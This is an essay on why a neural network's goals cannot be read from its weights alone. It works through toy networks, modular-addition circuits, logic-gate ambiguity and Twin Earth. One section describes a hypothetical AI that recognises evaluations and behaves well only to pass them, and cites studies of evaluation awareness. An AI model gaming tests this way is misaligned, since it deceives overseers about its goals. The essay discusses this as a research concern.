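# Why saying what a neural network's weights are aimed at requires interpreting its representations against inputs

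## What does it mean to say what a network's weights are aimed at?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what such a network is doing. One of its hopes, as the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is to learn an AI system's goals by examining its internal processes. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight exactly, but the file contains only numbers, while a goal concerns things such as keys, cheese or passwords. Anyone who claims to know what a network's weights are aimed at must therefore explain how the numbers relate to such things.

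### Weights, activations and internal variables

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through a series of layers. A typical unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input, so the stored file contains the weights but not the activations.

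Nobody can follow many thousands of activations at once, so researchers look for internal variables, which are pieces that they can treat as carrying one item of information each. An internal variable may be a single unit, a channel (a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in an image), or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many units).

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. Programmers give variables names such as "price" or "speed", but the compiled binary usually lacks them. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the binary instructions, the network's architecture to the machine that runs them, and the activations to the contents of memory. To reverse-engineer the binary, a person must work out how memory divides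 into variables and what each variable represents. The arithmetic in y = x + 5 is clear, but x might be a temperature or a bank balance. Olah holds that, similarly, one can understand a weight only by understanding the activations it connects. He also notes that x and y ultimately get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them, which leaves open the possibility that one could recover the missing names from the program alone if it were large enough.

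In *Visualizing Weights*, a 2021 paper on image-recognition networks, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues point out that every weight and activation is easy to observe, but it is hard to determine what the values represent. They label each neuron with a synthetic picture of what activates it, and compare these pictures to automatic variable names. The pictures make it possible to see, from the weights into a neuron that responds to cars, that it responds to windows above wheels. People can view the first layer's weights directly as small images, without such labels, because those weights connect to the red, green and blue channels of the photograph. But this still relies on knowing which channel is red. That knowledge is part of the network's input code, the key to what each input channel, pixel or token (a chunk of text) stands for, which the weights do not include.

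### Content, belief and goal

The content of an internal variable is what it stands for, such as cheese or the number 5. The word "feature", common in interpretability, blurs the difference between a variable and its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use it sometimes for a neuron or direction and sometimes for what the neuron or direction represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences speak of representation, adopts "internal state" as a neutral term for something measured that may or may not have content. "Internal variable" is also neutral, because a researcher can locate one and measure it precisely before knowing what it stands for or whether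 it stands for anything.

A system can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. Chalmers gives the example of a dangerous outcome, such as an earthquake or a war. A system that believes a war has broken out and a system that has the war as its goal represent the same state of affairs, but the difference between them matters greatly for people's safety. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough either, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on it.

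Philosophers distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. On the usual view, as PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* puts it, a belief has the function of matching the world, whereas a desire has the function of getting the world to match it. In a thermostat, which Chalmers uses as a minimal case, one state represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, and another aims at its being 70. Attributing a goal to a network therefore involves a claim about content, which is the state of affairs represented, and a claim about role, which is whether the system is built to bring that state about or only to register it. The wiring between an internal variable and the outputs clearly bears on role. The difficulty is in determining content, particularly goal content, the state of affairs that would satisfy the goal.

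In one sense a lasting goal has to be in the weights. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist while inactive, as a person's belief that Paris is the capital of France persists during sleep. A network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights, so the weights are the natural place for any goal it has between runs. Whether anyone could read the goal's content from the weights is a separate question.

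### Three kinds of evidence

Imagine a small network that steers an agent through a grid of squares. For each square the network receives two numbers: a is 1 if the square holds a key and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 if the object in the square is red and 0 if it is not. One unit for each square computes

h = max(0, a + b − 1),

which comes to 1 when a and b are both 1, and to 0 in every other case. Further weights raise the score of whichever move brings the agent closer to a square where h is 1. The agent seeks red keys.

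Structural evidence is what an investigator can learn from the weights and architecture without running the network. Here the investigator finds the formula for h and the connections from h to the moves, and can tell exactly which two input channels must both be on for h to make the output favour certain options. But the words "red" and "key" come from the input code, which specifies what a and b represent, and even the word "move" depends on knowing what the output numbers control.

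An investigator gathers input-response evidence by running the network on chosen inputs and recording which ones activate an internal variable, whatever the network then does. For example, a red key activates the variable h, while a blue key, a red ball and an empty square leave it at 0. The readings would be the same if the investigator first cut the connection to the agent's motors, so they cannot show that the agent is aimed at getting the key. An identical variable could exist in a network that moves its agent away from red keys.

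Behavioural evidence comes from observing the network's outputs or actions. The observer places the agent in various grids and watches it walk past blue keys and red balls to reach red keys. This doesn't require looking inside the network, but it depends heavily on the choice of grids. If red keys were the only red objects in every test, an agent that sought anything red would behave the same way as one that sought red keys.

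It is harder to tell what a real agent is aiming at. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text descriptions of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up this useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The team conjectures that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model might be drawn to keys as such, or it might mistakenly believe that they are useful, and we can't tell which from these counts.

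The same team then trained probes, small classifiers that predict facts about the input from the activations, to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were correct on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the agent was often pursuing the goal square with a poor idea of where things were. If we looked only at behaviour, those moves would count as evidence against its having the goal. The result is only suggestive, because the agent's moves as a whole fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, and changing activations by hand at a single layer, in the positions where the probes had read them, had no effect on what the agent did.

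### Why people want more than behaviour

Arghal and colleagues mention a second weakness of behavioural evidence, the one that troubles people who work on AI safety. A system with an unwanted goal may still act well when tested, because acting well serves that goal. Suppose a system must pass a test before its developers release it. If it can tell that it is being tested, it has reason to pass whether its goal is the one its developers intended or a different one that it can pursue only after release.

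An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If a system with the intended goal would pass a test with probability 0.99, and a system that has an unwanted goal and recognises the test would pass with probability 0.98, then a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and the examiner learns almost nothing about which goal the system has.

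Current language models have some ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being evaluated. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that once a model conditions its behaviour on whether it is in a test, test results become weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment. It adds that in one earlier study even the best model was worse than a simple human baseline at telling tests from deployment.

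A model can detect a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues that looked for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model goes along with requests under the two conditions, and found one above 1 per cent in only five of twenty-five models. The case for distrusting behavioural tests therefore rests more on what a capable system could do than on how often current systems have been caught doing it. That is still a good reason to want another kind of evidence, and Williams and colleagues describe detecting misaligned processing that outward behaviour does not reveal as a major hope for interpretability. Weights are especially attractive for this purpose because a network that is not running cannot detect that it is being inspected.

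### The argument

Against the hope of reading goals from weights alone stands a short argument.

1. A goal is identified by what would satisfy it.
2. For most goals, what would satisfy them is a state of the world.
3. The same weights are compatible with different assignments of world states to internal variables.
4. So something besides the weights must supply the assignment.

In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) describes the standard view of desire, on which a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p obtains. Step 1 applies this view to goals. Step 2 includes the word "most" because some goals may concern only numbers, and one can describe a circuit for modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, without mentioning anything outside mathematics. The red-key agent illustrates step 3. Suppose a now indicates lamps instead of keys, and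 b indicates green instead of red. This is a relabelling, a change in what the inputs and outputs stand for that leaves every weight as it was. The formula for h is unchanged, but the agent now seeks green lamps.

Some critics object to step 1. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, describe Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy, so "she drinks milk" does not capture what would satisfy her. This is a limited problem for step 1, since a more specific state of affairs could replace the simple one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and conclude that measures of goal-directedness record how well a formal model fits a system and reveal no objective property of it.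 If they are right, there may be no single goal content that the weights could fix or leave open.

Another reply challenges step 2 by appealing to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Chalmers holds that mental states have narrow content as well as content that depends on their surroundings, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. Externalists oppose this reply because, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, they hold that internal features never fully ground what a person can represent.

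Step 3 looks safest when the network is tiny. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) hypothesizes that in a richer system the internal relations could themselves fix what each state represents, unlike a string of bits, which can be decoded in many ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) poses a more modest challenge, in which an internal variable gets its content from its causal role, provided that the inputs and outputs already have content. On that view, only the inputs and outputs can be relabelled, and once they have labels, the network's wiring determines what the internal variables represent.

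One can also accept that the weights leave the assignment open but dispute what follows. "Supply" in step 4 could refer to what makes an internal variable stand for keys, or to how an investigator could find out that it does. Something can be evidence of what a variable stands for without being what makes it stand for that. For example, a coin's weight does not make it a euro, but a person who has handled many coins can often identify one by its weight. Similarly, a reader trained on many networks with known goals might be able to identify a new network's goal from its weights, even if nothing in the weights constitutes that goal.

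The missing "something" could be the input code. It could also be the network's history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses theories that tie content to function, including Nicholas Shea's, which holds that a newly assembled system has no settled content until it has interacted with its environment and learned from feedback. A third possibility is records of which inputs excite a unit. All three lie outside the weights, and none is an observation of how the finished network acts, so a person could accept the whole argument and still deny that finding out a network's goal requires behavioural tests.

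## Why can an arithmetic circuit be described without mentioning the world?

One of the few learned mechanisms that anyone has worked out nearly in full does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 100 + 20 is 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. The network receives two number tokens and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and gives the one with the highest score. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it only memorised them. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it was also getting nearly all the other pairs right. This delayed jump is the "grokking" of the title, and it means the network must have learned a general method by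 then.

### Addition as rotation

The method turns numbers into angles, like the positions of a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 100 and 20, the pointer moves 100 marks from zero and then 20 more, which takes it past zero to 7. The network does this on several dials at once, each with a different frequency. On a dial with frequency k, adding 1 moves the pointer k marks.

Write w for 2πk/113. The embedding, a table of weights that gives each token a list of 128 numbers, places the pointer for token a at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle layers then combine the two positions through a pair of trigonometric identities:

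cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of a pointer that has turned through both numbers. For each candidate answer c, the output weights then turn the pointer back by c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

If c is the right answer, the pointer is back at zero and the cosine is 1, its maximum. The score for c is a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each frequency k. The main network in the paper uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so the two frequencies together easily distinguish it from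 the right one.

Nanda and colleagues found from the weights that the embedding has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and that the map from the last hidden layer to the scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at five of them. They found from the activations that the middle layers compute the sines and cosines of a + b, which account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along the ten directions given by the output weights. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

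Researchers could not have identified this method from correct sums alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the rotation method "clock" and found that networks can also learn a different method, called "pizza", or run several methods in parallel.

The account of the clock method refers only to mathematics. The trigonometry would be the same whether the tokens stood for seats at a round table or only for numbers. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, points out that similar mathematical explanations of the brain are also neutral about the environment. But the account does depend on the input code at one point. To find frequencies in the embedding, a researcher has to line up the tokens from 0 to 112 and look for waves along the row. Shuffling the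 row would almost certainly make the waves disappear, without changing any of the weights.

### Seven tokens and 5,040 ways to number them

A smaller network makes it easier to see how much depends on the numbering. Suppose a network adds a and b modulo 7 using only frequency 1, so that its score for each possible answer c is cos(2π(a + b − c)/7). Given 3 and 5, it scores 1 highest, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

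Suppose we now relabel every token x as 3x mod 7, in both the inputs and the outputs. The tokens that stood for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 now stand for 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. No weight has changed, so the same pair of input tokens still produces the same output token. What was 3 + 5 = 1 is now 2 + 1 = 3, which is also correct. Every other sum is correct too, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b).

The frequency does change. If y is the new label, then y = 3x, so x = 5y, because 5 × 3 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The angle 2πx/7 therefore equals 2π(5y)/7, up to whole turns, and a researcher using the new labels would report frequency 5. Moving five marks forward on a dial of seven is the same as moving two marks back, so cos(2π·5y/7) equals cos(2π·2y/7), and sin(2π·5y/7) equals −sin(2π·2y/7). Frequency 5 is therefore equivalent to frequency 2 with the sign of the sine reversed. Two researchers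 could report different frequencies for the same weights and both be right.

There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 6 to the seven tokens. The network still adds modulo 7 under only six of them, including the original. These six multiply every original label by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, modulo 7. There are no others because 0 has to stay where it is, as the only number that leaves the rest unchanged when added to them, and the new label for 1 determines all the rest. If the token for 1 gets the new label m, then the token for 1 + 1 must get m + m, the token for 1 + 1 + 1 must get m + m + m, and so on. For example, if every label instead goes up by one, the network computes a + b − 1 modulo 7. If only 1 and 2 change places, the network's answer to 1 + 1 is 4.

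The network computes a cyclic group of order 7, and this more abstract description stays true under all 5,040 relabellings. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule must meet a few conditions, such as that every combination can be undone. A group is cyclic if combining one of its elements with itself repeatedly produces all the others. These conditions concern only how the elements combine, so their names don't matter. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work of Nanda and colleagues to group operations in general, where the elements need not be numbers and could be, for instance, ways of rearranging a list.

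The weights fix the structure, and the input code determines which token stands for which number. Someone who had only the weights, and who knew that the network added, could identify the token for 0 and cut the 5,040 candidate numberings to six. She couldn't narrow them further, because any of the other six tokens could equally well stand for 1. The complex numbers have the same ambiguity, since i and −i, the two square roots of −1, can be swapped without changing any of the arithmetic. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares this swap to a problem about logic gates.

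The same holds for modulus 113, where 112 relabellings preserve addition. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points settled on different frequencies, one of them on 2, 9, 19 and 31. Labelling explains part of that variety. If every token x in their main network became 14x mod 113, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 would become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, ignoring the signs of the sines. But relabelling cannot change how the frequencies relate to one another. For example, 42 is three times 14, and the frequencies that replace them, 3 and 1, have the same ratio. Relabelling also cannot change the number of frequencies, so it cannot turn the main network's five into the other network's four.

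Whether the network "adds" under the other relabellings depends on what counts as adding. Egan holds that it is enough for some mapping from physical states to numbers to turn the system's transitions into sums. By that standard, the network adds no matter what its tokens stand for. If the sums must be correct under the labels in use, it adds under only a few of those relabellings.

### Does the mechanism fix the mathematics?

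So far, the mechanism has determined the structure and left only the names open. Logic gates complicate this somewhat, because the same gate can compute two different functions. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. An electrical gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) notes that engineers' ordinary AND gates can be used either way. This is still only a relabelling of the two voltages.

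Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device whose two inputs and one output can each be low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. To treat the device as a logic gate, one has to sort the three levels into two digits, and there are two natural ways to do this.

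| Inputs, in either order | Output | If low and medium are 0 and high is 1 | If low is 0 and medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

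The device computes AND if we group low and medium together, and OR if we group medium and high together. Both groupings label the lower states 0 and the higher states 1, but they differ in which physical states count as the same.

The effect carries over to larger machines. Shagrir pairs the device with a second three-level gate that computes XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) under the first grouping and OR under the second. The pair therefore adds two binary digits under the first grouping, with XOR giving the sum and AND the carry, but is just two OR gates under the second. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had earlier made the much stronger claim that almost every physical system implements every program, but their arguments relied on grouping unrelated physical states together. Shagrir's groupings put neighbouring voltages together, and under each grouping the device has the causal structure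 expected of that kind of gate.

He concludes that something besides the mechanism must determine which computation a device performs, and that this is at least partly the content of its states. If low and medium both stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the device is an AND gate. He doesn't think every change of content matters. If low and medium stood for green and high stood for red, the device would still be an AND gate, because the same levels would be grouped together.

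Several philosophers reply that the device has a more basic computational structure, which involves no choice. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo hold that the full table of three levels gives the device's computation, and that AND and OR are further descriptions people may apply to it. Shagrir objects that this makes it too hard for two devices to perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few have a third voltage level. On the basic-structure view, those few perform a different computation from the rest, even though the explanation of how they sense things is the same. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence, arguing that a three-level device can do more than a two-level one. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, the view might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent.

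Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device must settle which function it computes, but thinks that what the device is wired to can settle this, with no mention of content. If the output drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, the device is an AND gate. Shagrir replies that a medium output might move the arm a little. Someone would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as movement, which is the same choice between two groupings, now applied to the arm's movements. Shagrir allows that facts about the wider environment might settle every such case, but thinks nobody has yet shown how.

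In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes two machines that each have two sensors, an arm and the same gate. In one, high voltages stand for pressure on the arm's surface, and the arm moves if either sensor is stimulated. In the other, low voltages stand for pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors are stimulated. OR explains the movement in the first machine and AND explains it in the second, so Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent. Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is causal. She says that once we specify how the gate behaves under each voltage, nothing about its computation remains indeterminate, so facts about what represents what aren't needed to determine it.

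For the question of what weights can reveal, the points both sides accept matter more than which side is right. Nobody disputes that the mechanism fixes the full three-level table. Even on Egan's account, the facts that distinguish the two machines include how the sensors connect to the gate, which someone inspecting only the gate would miss. A neural network's input code can be the same ordinary kind of fact. Curtis-Trudel offers a way to reconcile the two sides, on which a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and has several identities only because there are several schemes.

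The adding network needs such a scheme for its outputs as well as its inputs. The weights determine 113 scores for each pair of tokens, but the training procedure and the program that reads the scores make the highest one the answer. In the network with seven tokens, a reader who took the lowest score instead would find a tie between a + b + 3 and a + b + 4. The premise that the mechanism fixes the mathematics therefore holds for the most detailed description, which gives every score for every input. A less detailed description, such as "adds modulo 7", also requires deciding which states to treat as the same, and that decision need not mention anything in the world.

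Recent work on neural networks has found that the steps between input and output can also be explained in more than one way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for explanations that met the field's standards. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found that each was perfectly implemented in several places, where changing the internal variables by hand had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports a theorem that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables without restriction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a circuit has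 different interpretations at different levels of abstraction, so we should not expect a unique interpretation. The theorem is mostly a reason to restrict the translations, and the XOR network is tiny. But even in that network, the rival explanations differ on what the internal variables compute, though they match on every output and on what each input stands for.

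## What does a claim about a goal add to the mathematics?

An adding network only returns an answer, but a network that steers something has effects, and attributing a goal to it means claiming that it steers towards particular effects. A planner small enough to check by hand shows how much of that claim the weights support.

### A corridor of four cells

An agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. For each cell, its network receives two numbers: A is 1 if the cell holds cheese and 0 if it does not, and B does the same for a trap. There is a trap in cell 1 and cheese in cell 4. The network gives every cell a value v by the rule

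v = max(A, 0.9 × the higher of the values next door).

The 1 that comes from A is the reward, and 0.9 is the discount, which makes a reward worth a tenth less for each move the agent needs to reach it. All four values start at 0, and the network repeatedly applies the rule to every cell. After the first round, cell 4 has the value 1 and the others are still at 0. Cell 3 gets 0.9 in the second round because it is next to cell 4. Cell 2 gets 0.81 in the third round, and cell 1 gets 0.729 in the fourth. After that, the values stop changing.

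A controller compares the values on either side of the agent and turns on output R if the right value is higher, or output L if the left value is higher. In cell 2, the agent has 0.729 on its left and 0.9 on its right, so it goes right. It stops when it reaches a cell where A is 1.

The weights are 1 on each connection from channel A, 0 on each connection from channel B, and 0.9 between neighbours. Someone who reads them can conclude that the agent heads for the nearest cell where channel A is on.

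Suppose an engineer swaps the plugs on the two sensors, so that A is 1 for a trap and B is 1 for cheese. The values become 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and the agent in cell 2 goes left into the trap. No weight has changed, and the agent still heads for the nearest cell where channel A is on. If the engineer also swaps the cheese and the trap, A is on in cell 4 again, and every activation is the same as when the agent was heading for cheese. A complete recording of the activations would not show whether the agent was heading for the cheese or the trap, unless someone had also noted what was in the cells.

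What we call an agent's target can depend on its past as well as its weights. If an agent spent years finding cheese before the engineer rewired it, we could naturally say that it still seeks cheese and that the new wiring tricks it into mistaking traps for cheese. But suppose two factories make agents with identical networks. One connects A to a cheese sensor and sells the agents to grocers, while the other connects A to a trap sensor and sells them to a firm that clears old traps. Nobody would say that the second factory's agents are after cheese, even though they have the same weights as the first factory's agents.

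Most ways of renumbering the adding network's tokens made its sums false, and the layout of the corridor similarly limits how positions can be reassigned. There are 24 ways to match four positions to the four groups of units, and only two of them, the original order and its reverse, keep neighbouring units in neighbouring cells. But cheese enters the calculation only as a single number, so the rule for v would work just as well if that number stood for a trap or a lamp.

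The outputs need interpreting too. Suppose the engineer restores the sensors, removes the trap from the corridor, and crosses the wires to the motors. In cell 2, output R still comes on, but now it drives the agent left, away from the cheese, until it is pushing against the wall. An observer could call this a cheese-seeker with crossed wires, in which case the 0.9 in cell 3 is part of a plan that keeps failing. She could also call it a cheese-avoider in good working order, in which v measures how close each cell is to the thing to avoid. A controller that picked the lower value would retreat in the same way with the motors connected correctly. In a different machine, output L might close a valve, so "move left" describes an output only together with its effect.

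### Twin Earth and the coin machine

Putnam (1975) gives a philosophical version of the sensor exchange in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, where he asks what determines the things a word applies to. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call XYZ "water", and at ordinary temperatures it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, about fifty years before scientists on either planet can tell the liquids apart, a man called Oscar1 lives on Earth and his exact duplicate, Oscar2, lives on Twin Earth. They have the same thoughts, feelings and interior monologue. Yet Putnam holds that Oscar1's word "water" applies to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ. He concludes that "meanings" are not in the head.

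Putnam explains why the word "water" applied to H2O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. A person who points to a glass and says "this is water" is using the word for whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and it may take a great deal of science to discover what counts as the same. The sample, which is outside the speaker, helps determine what the word applies to, and other people can play a similar part. Putnam says his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, but his two words still apply to different trees, as they do when anyone else uses them.

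The argument is about words, but it extends to goals if we accept that a person wants the thing his words would refer to if he asked for it. When Oscar1 wants a glass of water, H2O would satisfy him and XYZ would only seem to. For Oscar2 it is the other way round.

The Twin Earth argument requires a stronger assumption than the corridor example. We can detect the sensor exchange by putting cheese in front of the agent and seeing which channel activates. No such test would distinguish the two Oscars in 1750, because each would respond to both liquids in the same way. If Putnam is right, even a full record of what a system responds to can fail to determine its content, and we also need to know which liquid was around when it learned the word. A reader who doubts this can still accept that the planner's weights don't determine its target. Putnam later gave the interpreter's purposes some role.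 In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he writes that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a soft-drink machine in place of the planets. The machine was built to take American quarters, and it enters an internal state, Q, whenever something of the right weight, size and material drops in. In the United States, Q stands for a quarter, and the machine makes a mistake if a well-made metal slug sets it off. When the machine is shipped to Panama, it also accepts the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which came from the same stock as American quarters. If its new owner chose it for that purpose, Q now stands for a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Dennett also considers adding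 a counter that keeps its tally of American coins during the journey, but the tally doesn't settle what Q stands for in Panama.

As a matter of physics, quarters, balboas and good slugs all put the machine into state Q, and an engineer could list these triggers without knowing what country she was in. But she could not tell from the list which triggers are correct. For Dennett, that depends on what people selected the machine to do, and if it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa would mean nothing. Nobody chooses the job of each internal variable in a trained network, but training keeps the weights that earn a good score, and one could treat this as a kind of selection. An agent that learned to follow channel A because doing so led to cheese would then be making a mistake when it walked into a trap, but someone would have to know about the training to say so.

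### A mathematical function and its gloss

Egan gives a general account of cases like these in *How to Think about Mental Content*. She separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the content that scientists give its states when they explain what the mechanism is good for. She calls this content a gloss.

One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of early vision. It takes in the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths it, and calculates how it changes across the image, which helps to locate the boundaries of objects. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of a system for hearing. Scientists describe its inputs as light intensities only because it helps an animal to see.

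An example closer to a goal comes from a theory of how people reach for things, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target and moves the hand until the difference is zero. If the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 25), the difference is (20, 20). Egan points out that a mariner could do the same subtraction to find his course to buried treasure, given the positions of his ship and the treasure relative to his home port. "Reduce the difference to zero" describes both cases without mentioning the cup or the treasure.

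A more general description can cover more cases, but it may still fail in new ones. Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. A physical duplicate is on another planet, where light behaves differently and the same states correlate with shadows. To sell on both planets, a textbook says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Readers on Earth find the book hard to use, and sales fall. The word also fails on a third planet, where the states correlate with something else. Similarly, we could say that the corridor agent seeks "cheese-or-traps", which is true under both wirings but false if A responds to lamps. The description that stays true under every rewiring is "the cell where channel A is on", which leaves out anything that a cell might hold.

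In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan treats talk of an agent's goal as a gloss, but she includes an "ecological component" in the scientific theory itself. This component consists of facts about the normal environment, such as which properties of the scene go with which internal states. For the planner, the rule for v is the mathematics. The ecological facts include A being on when a cell holds cheese and output R moving the agent to the right. "It wants cheese" is the gloss. Someone who has only the weights lacks both the gloss and the ecological facts, and Egan agrees that nobody can explain the agent's success without the ecological facts.

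She denies that the natural facts make one content the right one. A frog snaps at flies, which are also frog food and small dark moving things, and its internal state correlates with all three. She thinks a scientist studying the frog's role in the pond's ecosystem has reason to say "fly", while one studying how its eyes work has reason to say "small dark moving thing". If so, two people could know everything about an agent and its surroundings, agree about whether it walks into traps, and still describe its goal differently because they want to explain different things.

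### Does content explain anything?

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content is sometimes part of the explanation itself. He accepts Egan's two conditions for this. First, scientists must tell internal states apart partly by their content, so that a different content would mean a change in the system. Second, something other than the scientists' convenience must determine what the content is. He offers a case that he thinks meets both conditions.

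A 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao examined macaque brain cells that respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. Each cell has its own list of 50 numbers, called its axis, which records how strongly the cell responds to each feature. The cell's response to a face depends on the dot product of the two lists, which is calculated by multiplying each number for the face by the matching number in the axis and adding the results.

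If a face were described by two numbers instead of 50, it might be (0.6, 0.2), where 0.6 measures shape and 0.2 measures appearance. A cell with the axis (1, 0) gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, and a cell with the axis (0, 1) gives 0.2. Both cells compute a dot product. Heemskerk argues that since the function is the same, Chang and Tsao must distinguish the two kinds of cell by what they represent, shape or appearance.

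Heemskerk anticipates the objection that multiplying by (1, 0) and multiplying by (0, 1) are different functions, and replies that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in an axis. They come from how the cell responds to shape and appearance, and without that information we can learn very little from them about how the animal recognises faces. This reply seems too weak to show that the mathematics is the same, because in an artificial network the axes would be among the weights, so anyone could tell the two units apart without knowing what either represented. But it does show that the mathematics leaves out what a unit's inputs measure. If the first input measured appearance and the second measured shape, the unit with the axis (1, 0) would be an appearance unit, with its weights unchanged.

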